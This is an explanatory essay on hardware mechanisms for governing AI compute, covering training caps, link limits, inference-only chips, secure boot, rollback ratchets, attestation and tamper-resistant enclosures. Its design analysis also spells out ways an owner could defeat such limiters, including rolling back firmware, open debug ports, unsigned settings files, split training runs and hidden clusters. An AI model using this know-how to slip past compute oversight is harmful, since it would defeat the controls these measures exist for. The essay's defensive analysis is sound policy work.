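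An A100 performs at most about 312 trillion of these operations a second. One chip would take about 1,000 years to reach the ceiling, but 10,000 chips would take about 37 days. Each chip would do only 10²¹ operations, no more than a chip answering chatbot questions for the same 37 days. A counter on a single chip therefore cannot distinguish a large training run from ordinary work.

Enforcing a cap on training requires adding up the computation done by every chip involved. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a proposal by Petrie and his co-authors in which a security processor alongside each accelerator would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, stating how much computation had gone into that result. Adding up the receipts, back to the random numbers training began with, would give the total for the finished model. A simpler scheme gives each chip an allowance, which a regulator renews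 by licence.

Removing such a cap lets the owner continue past the ceiling but does not make the chip faster. The benefit therefore grows with time, and an inspector who finds the altered chip early can still prevent most of the harm. Someone could also leave the cap in place and split a large run into smaller ones that each stay below it. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest combining the cap with limits on cluster size or with central licence servers.

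A fixed cap on computation weakens even if everyone obeys it, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year. A model that requires ten times the permitted amount today would fit under the cap in just over two years.

A regulator could respond by lowering the cap at the same rate. After five years the cap would be 243 times lower, at about 4 × 10²² FLOP. A hundred A100s could do that much computation in roughly two weeks, so a rule written for the largest AI companies would then apply to universities and small firms.

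Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the threshold whenever a new model matches an older one's test results with less computation. They also want a wide safety margin, because such tests are imprecise. The designer therefore has to make the threshold adjustable. A threshold built permanently into the circuits would be hard to remove, but nobody could lower it. However, if an authoriser can lower the threshold, somebody might also raise it.

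The number of chips matters as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival countries to pause frontier AI. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. Caps on individual chips do not prevent this growth, and neither do speed limits if factories keep producing more chips.

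### Restricting the links between chips

Training on many chips depends on fast communication between them. The chips can work in parallel within each step, but every GPU must share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. A limit can cap how fast chips exchange data, or it can fix which chips may communicate.

Removing this kind of limit lets the owner join many chips into one large cluster but makes no difference to a single chip, so altering a handful gains them little. That is an advantage over a speed limit, where every altered chip is immediately useful.

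A regulator could impose the limit outside the chip, by requiring slow cables or keeping groups of chips physically apart, or build it into the chip's circuits or firmware. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider the outside version quicker to introduce and the built-in version more robust. Slow cables hardly count as a lock because the owner can replace them, so the limit depends on cameras and inspectors. A firmware cap is a lock, while a chip made without high-speed connections has no fast connection to unlock, but would also struggle with large models.

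The need to allow inference limits how tight the restriction can be. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that a single GPU has too little memory to hold a modern model. A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to store its weights. A rule that permits inference on such a model must allow fast links within groups of about that size, and each group could also do some training.

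New training methods can combine these groups over slow links. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the groups merge their changes only occasionally. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that Google DeepMind researchers got comparable results this way with about one-hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed.

In a simplified example of how that affects a cap, a model has 140 gigabytes of weights, each exchange moves the same amount of data, and each step takes 10 seconds of calculation. If the regulator limits the link to one gigabyte a second, each exchange takes 140 seconds.

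- With an exchange after every step, a step takes 150 seconds instead of 10, and training is 15 times slower than it would be with instant communication.
- With an exchange after every 100 steps, those steps take 1,140 seconds instead of 1,000, and training is only 14% slower.

To restore the original slowdown, the regulator would have to cut the bandwidth by another factor of 100. That might well disrupt legitimate work, and researchers could respond with training methods that need even less communication. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that link limits will be useful for long and recommend them only alongside measures that track total computation. Barnett lists distributed training among the developments that could deprive governments of the option of restraining AI. A cap on links is still worth considering as a stopgap, because a regulator could introduce one without waiting for new chips.

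### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", according to the science magazine Nautilus. For about ten years, the United States, China and ideally other countries would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explain the plan for general readers in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint ran in English. They write that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

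Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training requires and specialise in those that inference requires. He did not name them in the interview, but the way training works suggests the candidates:

1. In the forward pass, the model processes an example and produces an output. Inference consists of this step alone.
2. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the model to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error.
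3. In the update, the chip writes new values for the weights.

The backward pass is hard to block because, like the forward pass, it consists mostly of matrix multiplications. A chip that can multiply any matrices it receives could in principle do both. The claim is that, in practice, nobody could use these chips to train a frontier model efficiently. Whether that is true depends on what the designer leaves out of the chip.

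One option is to leave out arithmetic capacity. Yuan and Long note that decode needs little computation but a lot of memory, so a chip with modest arithmetic capacity and ample memory could write answers quickly but train slowly. It would also read long prompts slowly, because prefill needs a lot of arithmetic. Nobody could unlock the missing capacity, but an owner could make up for it with more chips, so this option amounts to a speed limit.

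A stricter option is to leave out the ability to change the weights. Eichengreen and his co-authors give the example of chips with an approved model's weights built into their circuits, which makes updating the weights impossible. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes a design of this type, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) mentions an existing chip of this type, the Taalas HC1, which it credits with ten times the performance of a GPU.

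Chips with fixed weights omit the ability to train, and combining any number of them does not add it. The removal formula does not apply because an owner who wanted to train would have to obtain different chips. Fixed weights would also make it impossible to strip out the safety training they contain, provided that the chip accepts no loadable additions to them. But the developer could not correct a flaw in those weights without adding filters around the chip or replacing it.

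Some designs fall in between. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip whose circuits fix one model architecture, the pattern of calculations, but whose owner loads the weights. The chip appears unable to train models, but it can run any new model of the same architecture trained elsewhere. Holliday suggested that inference-only chips could be restricted to approved models. On a chip with loadable weights, that restriction would be a lock, and removing it would let the owner run unapproved models but not train them.

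| Design | Training | Running an unapproved model |
|---|---|---|
| GPU with a rule against training in its firmware | Locked | Possible, unless a second lock prevents it |
| Fixed architecture, loadable weights | Omitted | Locked, if the chip checks for approval |
| Fixed architecture and weights | Omitted | Omitted |

Leaving a capability out of a chip restricts the chip's owner but not its manufacturer. Taalas says that a new model requires changes to only two of the chip's roughly 100 layers of wiring, and that it can ship cards about two months after receiving the weights. A factory could build an unapproved model into chips just as quickly. Makers of inference chips can also start making chips for training. Google's first AI chip, announced in 2016, was for inference, and a successor built for training was in use a year later, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU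 v2 to Ironwood* (2026). The plan therefore needs inspectors in the factories as well as the right chip design.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that governments could control the production of AI chips because so few companies are involved. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all of the most advanced chip-printing machines, using mirrors from a single German supplier. The paper adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. It concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and that governments could halt production in the worst case.

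The plan might also make economic sense. Frontier models change so often that a chip tied to one soon goes out of date. Eichengreen and his co-authors expect such chips to become more attractive once a pause stops new models from replacing old ones.

### The chips that already exist

A ban on new training-capable chips would not affect those already in data centres. The plan would register them, check that nobody is using them for training, and phase them out as inference-only chips become available. Until then, training on these chips is a locked function at best. The pause would probably also make each remaining chip more valuable to someone who wanted to cheat.

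Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that the scale of frontier training makes cheating difficult. He estimated that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Anyone cheating would have to hide a similar effort while pretending that the chips were doing something else. Fithian also expects most chips to be traceable, since companies record expensive equipment for tax purposes. He and his co-authors concede that a small model trained on one computer might escape notice. More efficient algorithms would also gradually reduce the number of chips that need to be hidden.

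The tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that checks on inference would slow training substantially, given today's algorithms, only if they met at least one of three conditions:

- The chips prove that declared work accounts for more than 95% of their computation.
- Operators wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy a partly trained model.
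- Inspectors repeat enough of the declared work to keep hidden data below 0.01% of what the chips send out.

Its author knew of no prototype that met any of them. In a fleet of two million chips, the first threshold's unexplained 5% would be 100,000 chips, about as many as Fithian thinks GPT-6 Astra needed.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports advances in cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular response. Anthropic suggests that these could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. But such a proof covers only the responses a company declares, and does not show that the company's other chips were idle. Lui's *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026) therefore lists measures to account for undeclared computation as a separate requirement.

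Until the tools are ready, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026). The main attraction of the hardwired pause is that people could keep using existing models, and a shutdown would prevent that.

Secret data centres are a further problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring covers only chips that inspectors know about. Researchers could develop better algorithms on a small hidden cluster and use them there, which would shorten the time until a hidden fleet is large enough to train a frontier model.

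A complete ban on training would also stop harmless work. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared projects. Lui instead discusses checking that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a ceiling on computation. This is arguably harder than checking that chips are used only for inference, but it would allow some training to continue. Because fine-tuning is a form of training, a hospital that wanted to adapt a model to its own records would need such an exception.

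## Locking the firmware and proving that it is locked

A limit written in firmware, such as Petrie's meter or a cap on links between chips, works only while the chip runs that firmware. Secure boot stops a chip from starting any other firmware, and attestation lets someone check remotely which firmware it started. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, warns cloud companies that attestation alone cannot ensure the integrity of what they buy, and also requires components to check their own firmware. A limiter likewise needs both secure boot and attestation, because the chip's owner may want to remove the limit.

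### Secure boot, stage by stage

When a chip receives power, its processor runs the instructions at a fixed address. In secure boot, those instructions are in read-only memory (ROM), which the factory builds into the circuit. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes one such design, for an open-source root-of-trust chip. Nobody can update the ROM after manufacture, so its designers kept it as simple as possible. It does a little setup, then checks the signature on the next stage of boot code before jumping to that stage.

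The check needs a public key that the owner cannot replace. A firmware file carries the public key that matches its signature, but anyone can create a new key pair and sign a file with it, as OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* points out. The ROM therefore uses keys that the maker wrote into one-time-programmable memory, often made of fuses that cannot be reset. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips published by the CHIPS Alliance, saves space by storing only a 384-bit hash of the maker's keys. The firmware file supplies the keys, and the chip checks that their hash matches the stored one.

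OpenTitan's second stage checks the third in the same way, but with a different key. According to OpenTitan, the maker signs the second stage and the chip's owner signs the third. A limit therefore has to be in a stage that the maker signs. If it were in the owner's stage, the owner could sign a version without the limit, and that version would pass every check.

Commercial accelerators have longer chains. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the H100's from driver code, patents, intercepted messages and a forum post by an Nvidia engineer:

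1. On boards that have one, an external security chip checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor, a small controller inside the GPU. The controller's own boot ROM checks the same firmware.
2. The server's driver supplies two signed files for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor copies the first file and verifies its signature.
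3. The code in the first file copies the second into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it.
4. The GPU System Processor starts the Secure Processor, which appears to handle attestation.

The firmware is copied before it is checked because a file in the server's memory could change after the check. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that hardware prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset. Hopper is the GPU generation that includes the H100, and Blackwell is its successor.

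Gu and colleagues could not work out exactly how the last handover happens, because it takes place inside the GPU and Nvidia has not published the details. Anyone judging a limit on an H100 must therefore take part of the chain on trust.

If any check fails, an OpenTitan device shuts down instead of starting and prints a fault code with some of the detail removed, according to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Specification*. Stopping protects the limit best, but it means a single damaged file can disable an expensive accelerator. Some designs instead load a known good copy of the firmware. The Microchip CEC1736, the external security chip that Gu and colleagues identify in the H100's chain, can store such "golden" images, according to ITPro Today's *Microchip Adds Real-Time Security to Its Root of Trust Silicon Tech*. Loading a copy made before the limit existed would remove the limit, so the recovery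 copy needs the same limit or a tighter one. With a tighter limit, an owner gains nothing by deliberately triggering a recovery.

### Following one update

Suppose that version 7 of a GPU's firmware has no limit and version 8 holds the chip to 20% of full speed. In simplified form, the update goes like this:

1. The chip maker computes a hash of the new code together with its version number and signs the hash.
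2. The data centre's operator writes the signed file to the flash memory beside the GPU. The speed does not change yet, because the GPU is still running version 7.
3. The operator resets the GPU. The boot ROM copies in the first part of version 8 and checks the maker's key against the fuses, the version number against a stored minimum, and the signature against the code.
4. Each stage checks the next until the code that sets the speed is running. The GPU now runs at 20% of full speed.
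5. Once version 8 has started correctly, the chip raises the stored minimum from 7 to 8.

### Preventing a return to older firmware

Until the fifth step, the owner can reinstall version 7 and get full speed back. Version 7 still has a valid signature, because a signature shows who made a file but not whether it is current. Petrie calls the stored minimum a ratchet because it can rise but never fall. In his plan, new chips leave the factory with the ratchet already raised, and owners of older chips raise it when they install the update.

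Chips often build the ratchet from fuses, each of which can change from 0 to 1 but not back. Caliptra's ratchet has 128 fuse bits, according to the CHIPS Alliance, so the maker can raise the minimum at most 128 times. Monthly increases would use them up in just under 11 years, and weekly increases in about two and a half. A counter in rewritable memory would not run out, but it would need protection against someone restoring an old value.

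To save fuses, a maker can give several releases the same security number and raise it only for serious flaws, but an owner can then move freely among those releases. Petrie warns that a chip can keep using any released version above its minimum, including one with a known vulnerability. A flaw that defeats the limit therefore remains usable on each chip until that chip's minimum rises, even if the maker fixed it in a later release.

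The ratchet also makes mistakes harder to undo. If version 8 crashes under some workloads, operators cannot return to version 7. Normally, the maker could reissue the old code under a higher number, but here that would release a signed version without the limit. The maker has to fix version 8 instead, which is a reason to test it on a few machines before raising the minimum everywhere.

Nvidia lists rollback protection among the H100's features in the product brief that Petrie quotes. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, operators who use the confidential features of Hopper systems cannot go back from firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier. But Caliptra has a fuse that disables the version check, which is presumably useful during development. On a finished chip, disabling the check would leave the limit unlocked, so a reviewer should ask for the fuse's state as well as the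 minimum version.

### Closing the debugging ports

Engineers use a debugging port, usually JTAG, to pause a processor, read its memory and change values while it runs. Secure boot cannot protect a limit if this port is left open, because someone could use it to change the limit after the verified firmware has started.

Nertney and Mandakolathur report that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs disable the JTAG debug port in confidential mode, a setting that protects a customer's data from the company operating the server. The GPU also gives the server's maintenance controller, a small second computer for remote repairs, little more than basic health information in this mode. But the operator chooses whether to turn the mode on, so a limit that has to hold against the operator needs either ports that are closed in every mode or proof that confidential mode is on.

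A chip maker can close the debug ports permanently, which makes faulty chips harder to diagnose, or let a signed command reopen them. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* lists "secure debug unlock" as a standard service. The key that signs those commands needs as much protection as the key that signs firmware, since either could be used to remove the limit.

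An attacker could also tamper with a GPU through its control registers, which hold its current settings. In ordinary mode, the server's administrators can freely read and change them. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100 and got non-zero values from 7.94% of them in ordinary mode. In confidential mode the figure was 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses, and the researchers called on Nvidia to explain why those remain accessible. Anyone reviewing a speed limit should find out which register enforces it and who can write to that register.

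### Protecting the settings

Secure boot may check a program's code but not the settings the program reads. *How secure boot and trusted boot can be owner-controlled* argues that on most devices, changing the settings is as dangerous as changing the firmware, and criticizes manufacturers for giving settings far less attention.

Even a good secure boot system does not lock a limit stored in a separate, unsigned file. If version 8 read its 20% cap from such a file, the owner could change 20 to 100 and every signature check would still succeed.

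The simplest remedy is to put the number in the signed firmware, though the maker must then issue a new release for every change. A separately signed settings file is more flexible. Slides from the Flash Memory Summit (2019) describe a root of trust that checks signatures on both firmware and configuration files. Each settings file should name the chip it is for and carry its own version number. Without these, an owner could reuse an old file or one issued for a less restricted chip. Fuses can also hold the number, but an authoriser could then change it only a few times and in one direction.

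Each of these protections involves a choice, and a tester can look for signs that it has failed:

| Protection | Choice | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | Which stages only the maker can sign | Owners cannot repair or adapt those stages | A test file signed with an unknown key starts |
| Failed check | Stop, or load a recovery copy | Lost working time, or a second copy to keep secure | A damaged file starts, or recovery restores full speed |
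| Rollback protection | How often to raise the minimum | Fuses run out, and operators cannot undo a bad release | An older signed version starts |
| Debugging ports | Close permanently, or allow a signed unlock | Harder repairs, or another key to guard | A port responds on a finished chip |
| Settings | Firmware, signed file or fuses | Slow changes, or more files to sign and track | The speed changes but the firmware's hash does not |

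### How a chip proves what it is running

An authoriser cannot watch a chip start, so the chip has to supply evidence. Attestation has four steps:

1. **Challenge.** The verifier, the computer that will judge the evidence, sends the chip a new random number.
2. **Measurement.** The chip has hashed each piece of software and its settings before using them, and has kept the hashes where later software cannot alter them. These hashes are called measurements.
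3. **Reply.** The chip combines the random number and the measurements in a report and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. **Check.** The verifier confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip, that the signature is valid, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurements are on its approved list.

The toy signature scheme from the licence example, with private key 7 and public key 3, shows what each check catches. Say that the approved firmware has the measurement 20 and the verifier sends the number 9. The chip adds them to get 29 and signs the result. 29⁷ leaves a remainder of 17 after division by 33, so the signature is 17. The verifier computes 17³ = 4,913, which leaves a remainder of 29, and accepts the report. An owner without the limiter might try three things:

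- **Send an old reply.** The next day, the verifier sends 14 and expects 14 + 20 = 34, which leaves a remainder of 1. The old signature still gives 29, and the verifier rejects it.
- **Report honestly.** The firmware without the limit has the measurement 21. The signature is valid, but 21 is not on the approved list.
- **Alter the report.** The verifier sends 9, the chip signs 9 + 21 = 30, and the owner changes 21 to 20 in the report. The verifier now expects 29, but the signature gives 30.

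According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each H100 GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines a secret stored in its fuses with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs reports. The verifier traces this key through a chain of five certificates to Nvidia, using its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, and checks with an online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. Each report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier compares these hashes with reference values from Nvidia, and a single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

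Nvidia's reference values are not enough to show that a limiter is present. The verifier looks up the values for whichever firmware version is listed in the report, so a genuine version without the limit could pass. An authoriser needs a shorter list of only the versions and settings that include the limit, as well as proof that the ratchet has moved. Petrie suggests adding the ratchet's value to the report if it is not already there.

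The authoriser also has to control the verifier. In Nvidia's arrangement, the customer runs the verifier to confirm that the data centre's operator has not tampered with the GPU. With a limiter, the customer may be the one tampering, and could ignore a failed check.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists three assumptions behind unforgeable attestation: nobody can extract the signing keys from the chip, the manufacturer does not know them, and the root of trust is secure. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's confidential mode is meant to resist basic physical attacks but not sophisticated ones, so the first assumption may fail against a well-equipped owner.

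A report can also be authentic but wrong. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend a small, separate module for cryptographic operations, because simple components tend to have fewer hidden flaws. They caution that the module's output is only as trustworthy as the information it receives. If someone falsifies the speed reading before it reaches the module, the module will sign the false figure.

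### Releasing a model's key only to a machine that passes

Attestation by itself only provides information. It can enforce a limit if the owner has to pass the check to get something they want, such as the key to an encrypted model:

1. The developer encrypts the model's weights and sends them to the data centre, where nobody can use them without the key.
2. The machine starts the approved software in a protected area of memory. The software creates a temporary pair of keys there and puts the public one in the attestation report.
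3. The developer's key server checks the report.
4. If the report passes, the server encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the software in the protected area can decrypt it.
5. That software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model.

If the owner starts the machine without its limiter, the measurements change, the report fails the check and the server does not send the model's key. The machine still works, but it cannot load that model. The report has to include the temporary key because otherwise a compliant machine could pass the check and another machine could receive the model's key.

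The same method can protect a limiter in the operating software. If the measured software includes the filter that screens users' requests, nobody can get the key without also running the filter. A hospital could then run a restricted model on its own servers and keep its patients' records there. The developer would take a larger risk than if it kept the model on its own servers, though, because anyone who broke into the protected area would get the weights.

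The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a working demonstration that the institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, built with Mithril Security, a start-up. In the demonstration, an "AI custodian" leases a model to a borrower, who runs it on their own machines but is not trusted with the weights. The model runs in an enclave, a protected area of memory, on Intel processors. The custodian can keep the weights hidden, get a reliable record of how much computing the borrower uses, and shut the model down with a switch that the borrower cannot remove.

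The demonstration combined protected weights, a usage record and an off-switch, but it was not ready for use. It ran on ordinary processors rather than accelerators, which made it slow, and the institute said some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures.

Speed is much less of an obstacle now. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support confidential computing, which encrypts data on its way to the GPU and keeps it in memory that the server's operator cannot read. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. In 2026 NVIDIA reported minimal performance loss when it ran the language model Qwen 3.5 with confidential computing on Blackwell. NVIDIA's developer talk *Confidential Computing* mentions that a model's creator can require the model to run only on confidential GPUs.

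Model size was also a problem. A top open model needs a terabyte of memory, but eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each hold only 640 gigabytes, and their eight-GPU mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts those links for groups of up to eight GPUs. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026).

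A machine that has passed the check keeps the model's key for as long as the protected software runs. Nvidia's design destroys the GPU's own encryption keys at every reset, and a developer can write the software so that it also discards the model's key then and has to pass the check again. For long-running machines, the developer can require a new check every few hours. The customer then depends on the developer's key server, and a hospital would need to know what happens if that server fails.

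The method also protects only the models that a developer encrypts. An owner who removes a chip's limiter can still run any open-weight model on it or train a new one. Releasing keys after attestation is therefore a good way to keep a particular model within its limits, but it cannot replace a limit on the chip.

### The CNAS security module

In a January 2024 CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed building a security module into every high-performance data-centre chip. They sketched an example architecture rather than a detailed design. The module would check for valid firmware and any required licence, and would block a chip whose firmware was out of date.

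Rollback protection stops a chip from returning to older firmware but lets it stay on its present version indefinitely. The CNAS design goes further by requiring up-to-date firmware, so owners would have to install a security fix to keep using their chips. This would deal with the flaw in an old release that Petrie worried about, but it would also let whoever issues the updates force changes on every owner.

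CNAS found that AI chips already had some of the necessary parts. It estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to add the rest, with physical security as the main technical challenge. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, on sale in 2026, have roughly half of the design:

| Part of the design | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|
| Runs only signed firmware | Yes |
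| Blocks older firmware | Yes |
| Remote attestation | Yes, as part of confidential computing |
| Stops working until the owner installs an update | Apparently not |
| Stops working without a licence | No |
| Resists physical tampering | Basic attacks only |

Customers wanted the first three parts because they protect customers' data, but they have less reason to want a part that could stop their chips. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches and never will, and compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The comparison is partly fair, but whoever holds Nvidia's signing key could already issue firmware that disables a chip. Owners can currently decline to install such firmware, and the CNAS module would take away that choice.

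### Choosing a signature algorithm

Secure boot fails if someone can forge the maker's signature. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, discovered mathematical flaws in cryptography that helps secure the internet. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

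It is unclear from the statement whether chips use any of the affected algorithms to check firmware, so designers should prepare for the possibility that they do. A software update can replace a weak algorithm on a website but not one in a chip's boot ROM. Anyone who could forge the maker's signature could then make every chip of that design run firmware that lacks the limit. Attestation might still expose the change, because the firmware measurements would not match the expected values, but only if the reports are signed with an algorithm that remains secure.

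Makers have better protection against a leaked key than against a broken algorithm. According to OpenTitan, an earlier version of its design had room for eight public keys, each with a byte of one-time memory that could cancel it. The maker could cancel a key only during manufacturing, which protected new chips but not those already sold. Spare keys don't help if the algorithm is broken, because they all depend on it.

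*Boot, ROM execution and Patching*, an OpenTitan proposal, would use fuses to correct the boot code, in the factory or later. That might let a chip switch to a second algorithm already in its ROM. But it would also create a way to change code that is supposed to be unchangeable, and the designer would have to protect that mechanism as carefully as the code itself.

A large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems behind RSA and ECDSA, the most common older signatures, but as far as anyone knows, it could not solve the problems behind post-quantum signatures.

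| Signature | What its security depends on | Main drawback for firmware |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | The difficulty of factoring large numbers | A large quantum computer could forge it |
| ECDSA | A problem about points on elliptic curves | A large quantum computer could forge it |
| LMS | A hash function | Each key can sign only a fixed number of files, and the signer must never reuse part of it |
| SLH-DSA | A hash function | Large signatures that take longer to check |
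| ML-DSA | Problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions | Researchers have studied these problems for less time |

SLH-DSA looks like the best choice for the first check. Secure boot already relies on a hash function to fingerprint the firmware, so a signature based on hashing adds little that could fail. Its slowness hardly matters, because the chip checks the signature only at startup. *Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan*, which uses the algorithm's original name, reports that the check takes about 9.3 milliseconds. In the OpenTitan project's experiments, it took about six times as long as RSA and three times as long as ECDSA. The smallest standard SLH-DSA signature is 7,856 bytes, compared with 384 for a 3,072-bit RSA key, but it is still tiny beside a GPU's firmware. OpenTitan's ROM has supported the algorithm since its first chip samples in 2024, according to *Post-Quantum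 Secure Boot on OpenTitan*.

A chip can also require two signatures of different types, so that a forger has to break both. OpenTitan's current design supports ECDSA together with SLH-DSA. According to the CHIPS Alliance, a fuse setting in one version of Caliptra determines whether the chip checks ECDSA alone or both ECDSA and LMS. A buyer who sees "supports post-quantum signatures" on a data sheet should ask whether the chip they are buying requires them.

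New algorithms can have weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use, but it is still a good argument for using two signatures and for choosing finished standards over candidates.

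Attestation differs because the chip itself must sign reports, possibly several times a day. ML-DSA suits this better than the hash-based schemes, since it signs much faster than SLH-DSA and does not require the careful record-keeping that LMS does. Microsoft says Caliptra 2.1 includes ML-DSA, along with ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for exchanging keys.

When a developer sends a model's key to a customer, the key exchange is the most urgent part to replace, because someone could record the encrypted weights and the exchange today and decrypt both once they can break the exchange. A forged firmware signature is useful only on chips still in service when forgery becomes possible. But the developer can update the software that runs the exchange, while the first firmware check may be fixed for the life of the chip, so a designer has to get the firmware signature right before manufacture.

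For chips already sold, the first task is to find out which algorithms they use. Nertney and Mandakolathur omit these from their white paper, so a buyer of Hopper or Blackwell GPUs would have to ask Nvidia. If the ROM accepts only an older type of signature, an external security chip could check a newer type before it lets the GPU start. H100 boards with such a chip already check part of the firmware twice. The extra check would help against a remote attacker, but an owner could tamper with a separate chip on the board more easily than with the GPU's own circuits.

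## Protecting the hardware from physical tampering

Secure boot and attestation work only if the hardware's circuits are unaltered. An owner can remove an accelerator from its server and tamper with those circuits, with unlimited time and nobody watching. According to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with such access can undermine both attestation and the enforcement of signed firmware. In 2026 The Hacker News described an attack that works against the memory protection of Intel and AMD server processors, which is supposed to keep data private even from someone with physical access to the machine. Limits built into the circuits, such as Ma and Forzani's throttle, are also vulnerable to physical tampering.

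### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to alter. Tamper-evident hardware shows or records signs of alteration, such as a broken wax seal. Tamper-responding hardware disables itself when someone alters it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes responses that range from deleting the secrets on a chip to destroying the chip.

| Grade | Result of tampering | When it is enough |
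|---|---|---|
| Resistant | The owner spends time and money, and may end up with an unlocked chip | Removal costs more than it is worth |
| Evident | The owner may get an unlocked chip, but inspectors can find out | Inspectors can reach the chips, and the owner fears discovery |
| Responding | The chip loses its secrets or stops working | A few unlocked chips could do serious harm, or the owner does not care about discovery |

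Tamper resistance can be enough to deter an owner who only weighs the cost of removing a limiter against the gain. In the earlier example, removing a limiter that cut a chip's speed by 80% was worth up to $120,000, so protection that cost more than that to defeat would deter such an owner.

Tamper evidence deters only owners who want to hide their tampering, whom *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls covert adversaries. It does not deter an overt adversary, such as a state that has publicly left a treaty. The report concludes that tamper evidence is enough to verify how an owner has used a chip, but that a guarantee about future use requires a mechanism that disables the chip when it detects tampering. A limiter is a guarantee about future use, so it needs such a mechanism if the owner might openly defy the inspectors.

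### The flexHEG design

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG that adds two parts to an accelerator. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against a set of rules. A secure enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the accelerator and the accelerator's memory to prevent anyone from interfering with the checks. The owner could use a flexHEG just to prove claims about past work, such as how much computation went into a model. If the guarantee processor also blocks work that breaks the rules, the flexHEG is a limiter.

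In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had manufactured the design or tested it against physical attack. An early prototype exists, but it only measures power use.

The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the accelerator, which makes it easier to audit. Its maker can also publish the design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests making the processor powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main processing units in a Blackwell GPU, or about 0.5% of the chip's capacity, so that it can spot-check results. The processor could also read the accelerator's memory, network traffic, performance counters and power use. An owner who wanted to deceive it would then have to falsify several of these sources consistently.

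Rival states might suspect a backdoor in the guarantee processor. They could scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published design. They could also fit three processors from different makers and follow the majority, though each extra supplier could sabotage the chip.

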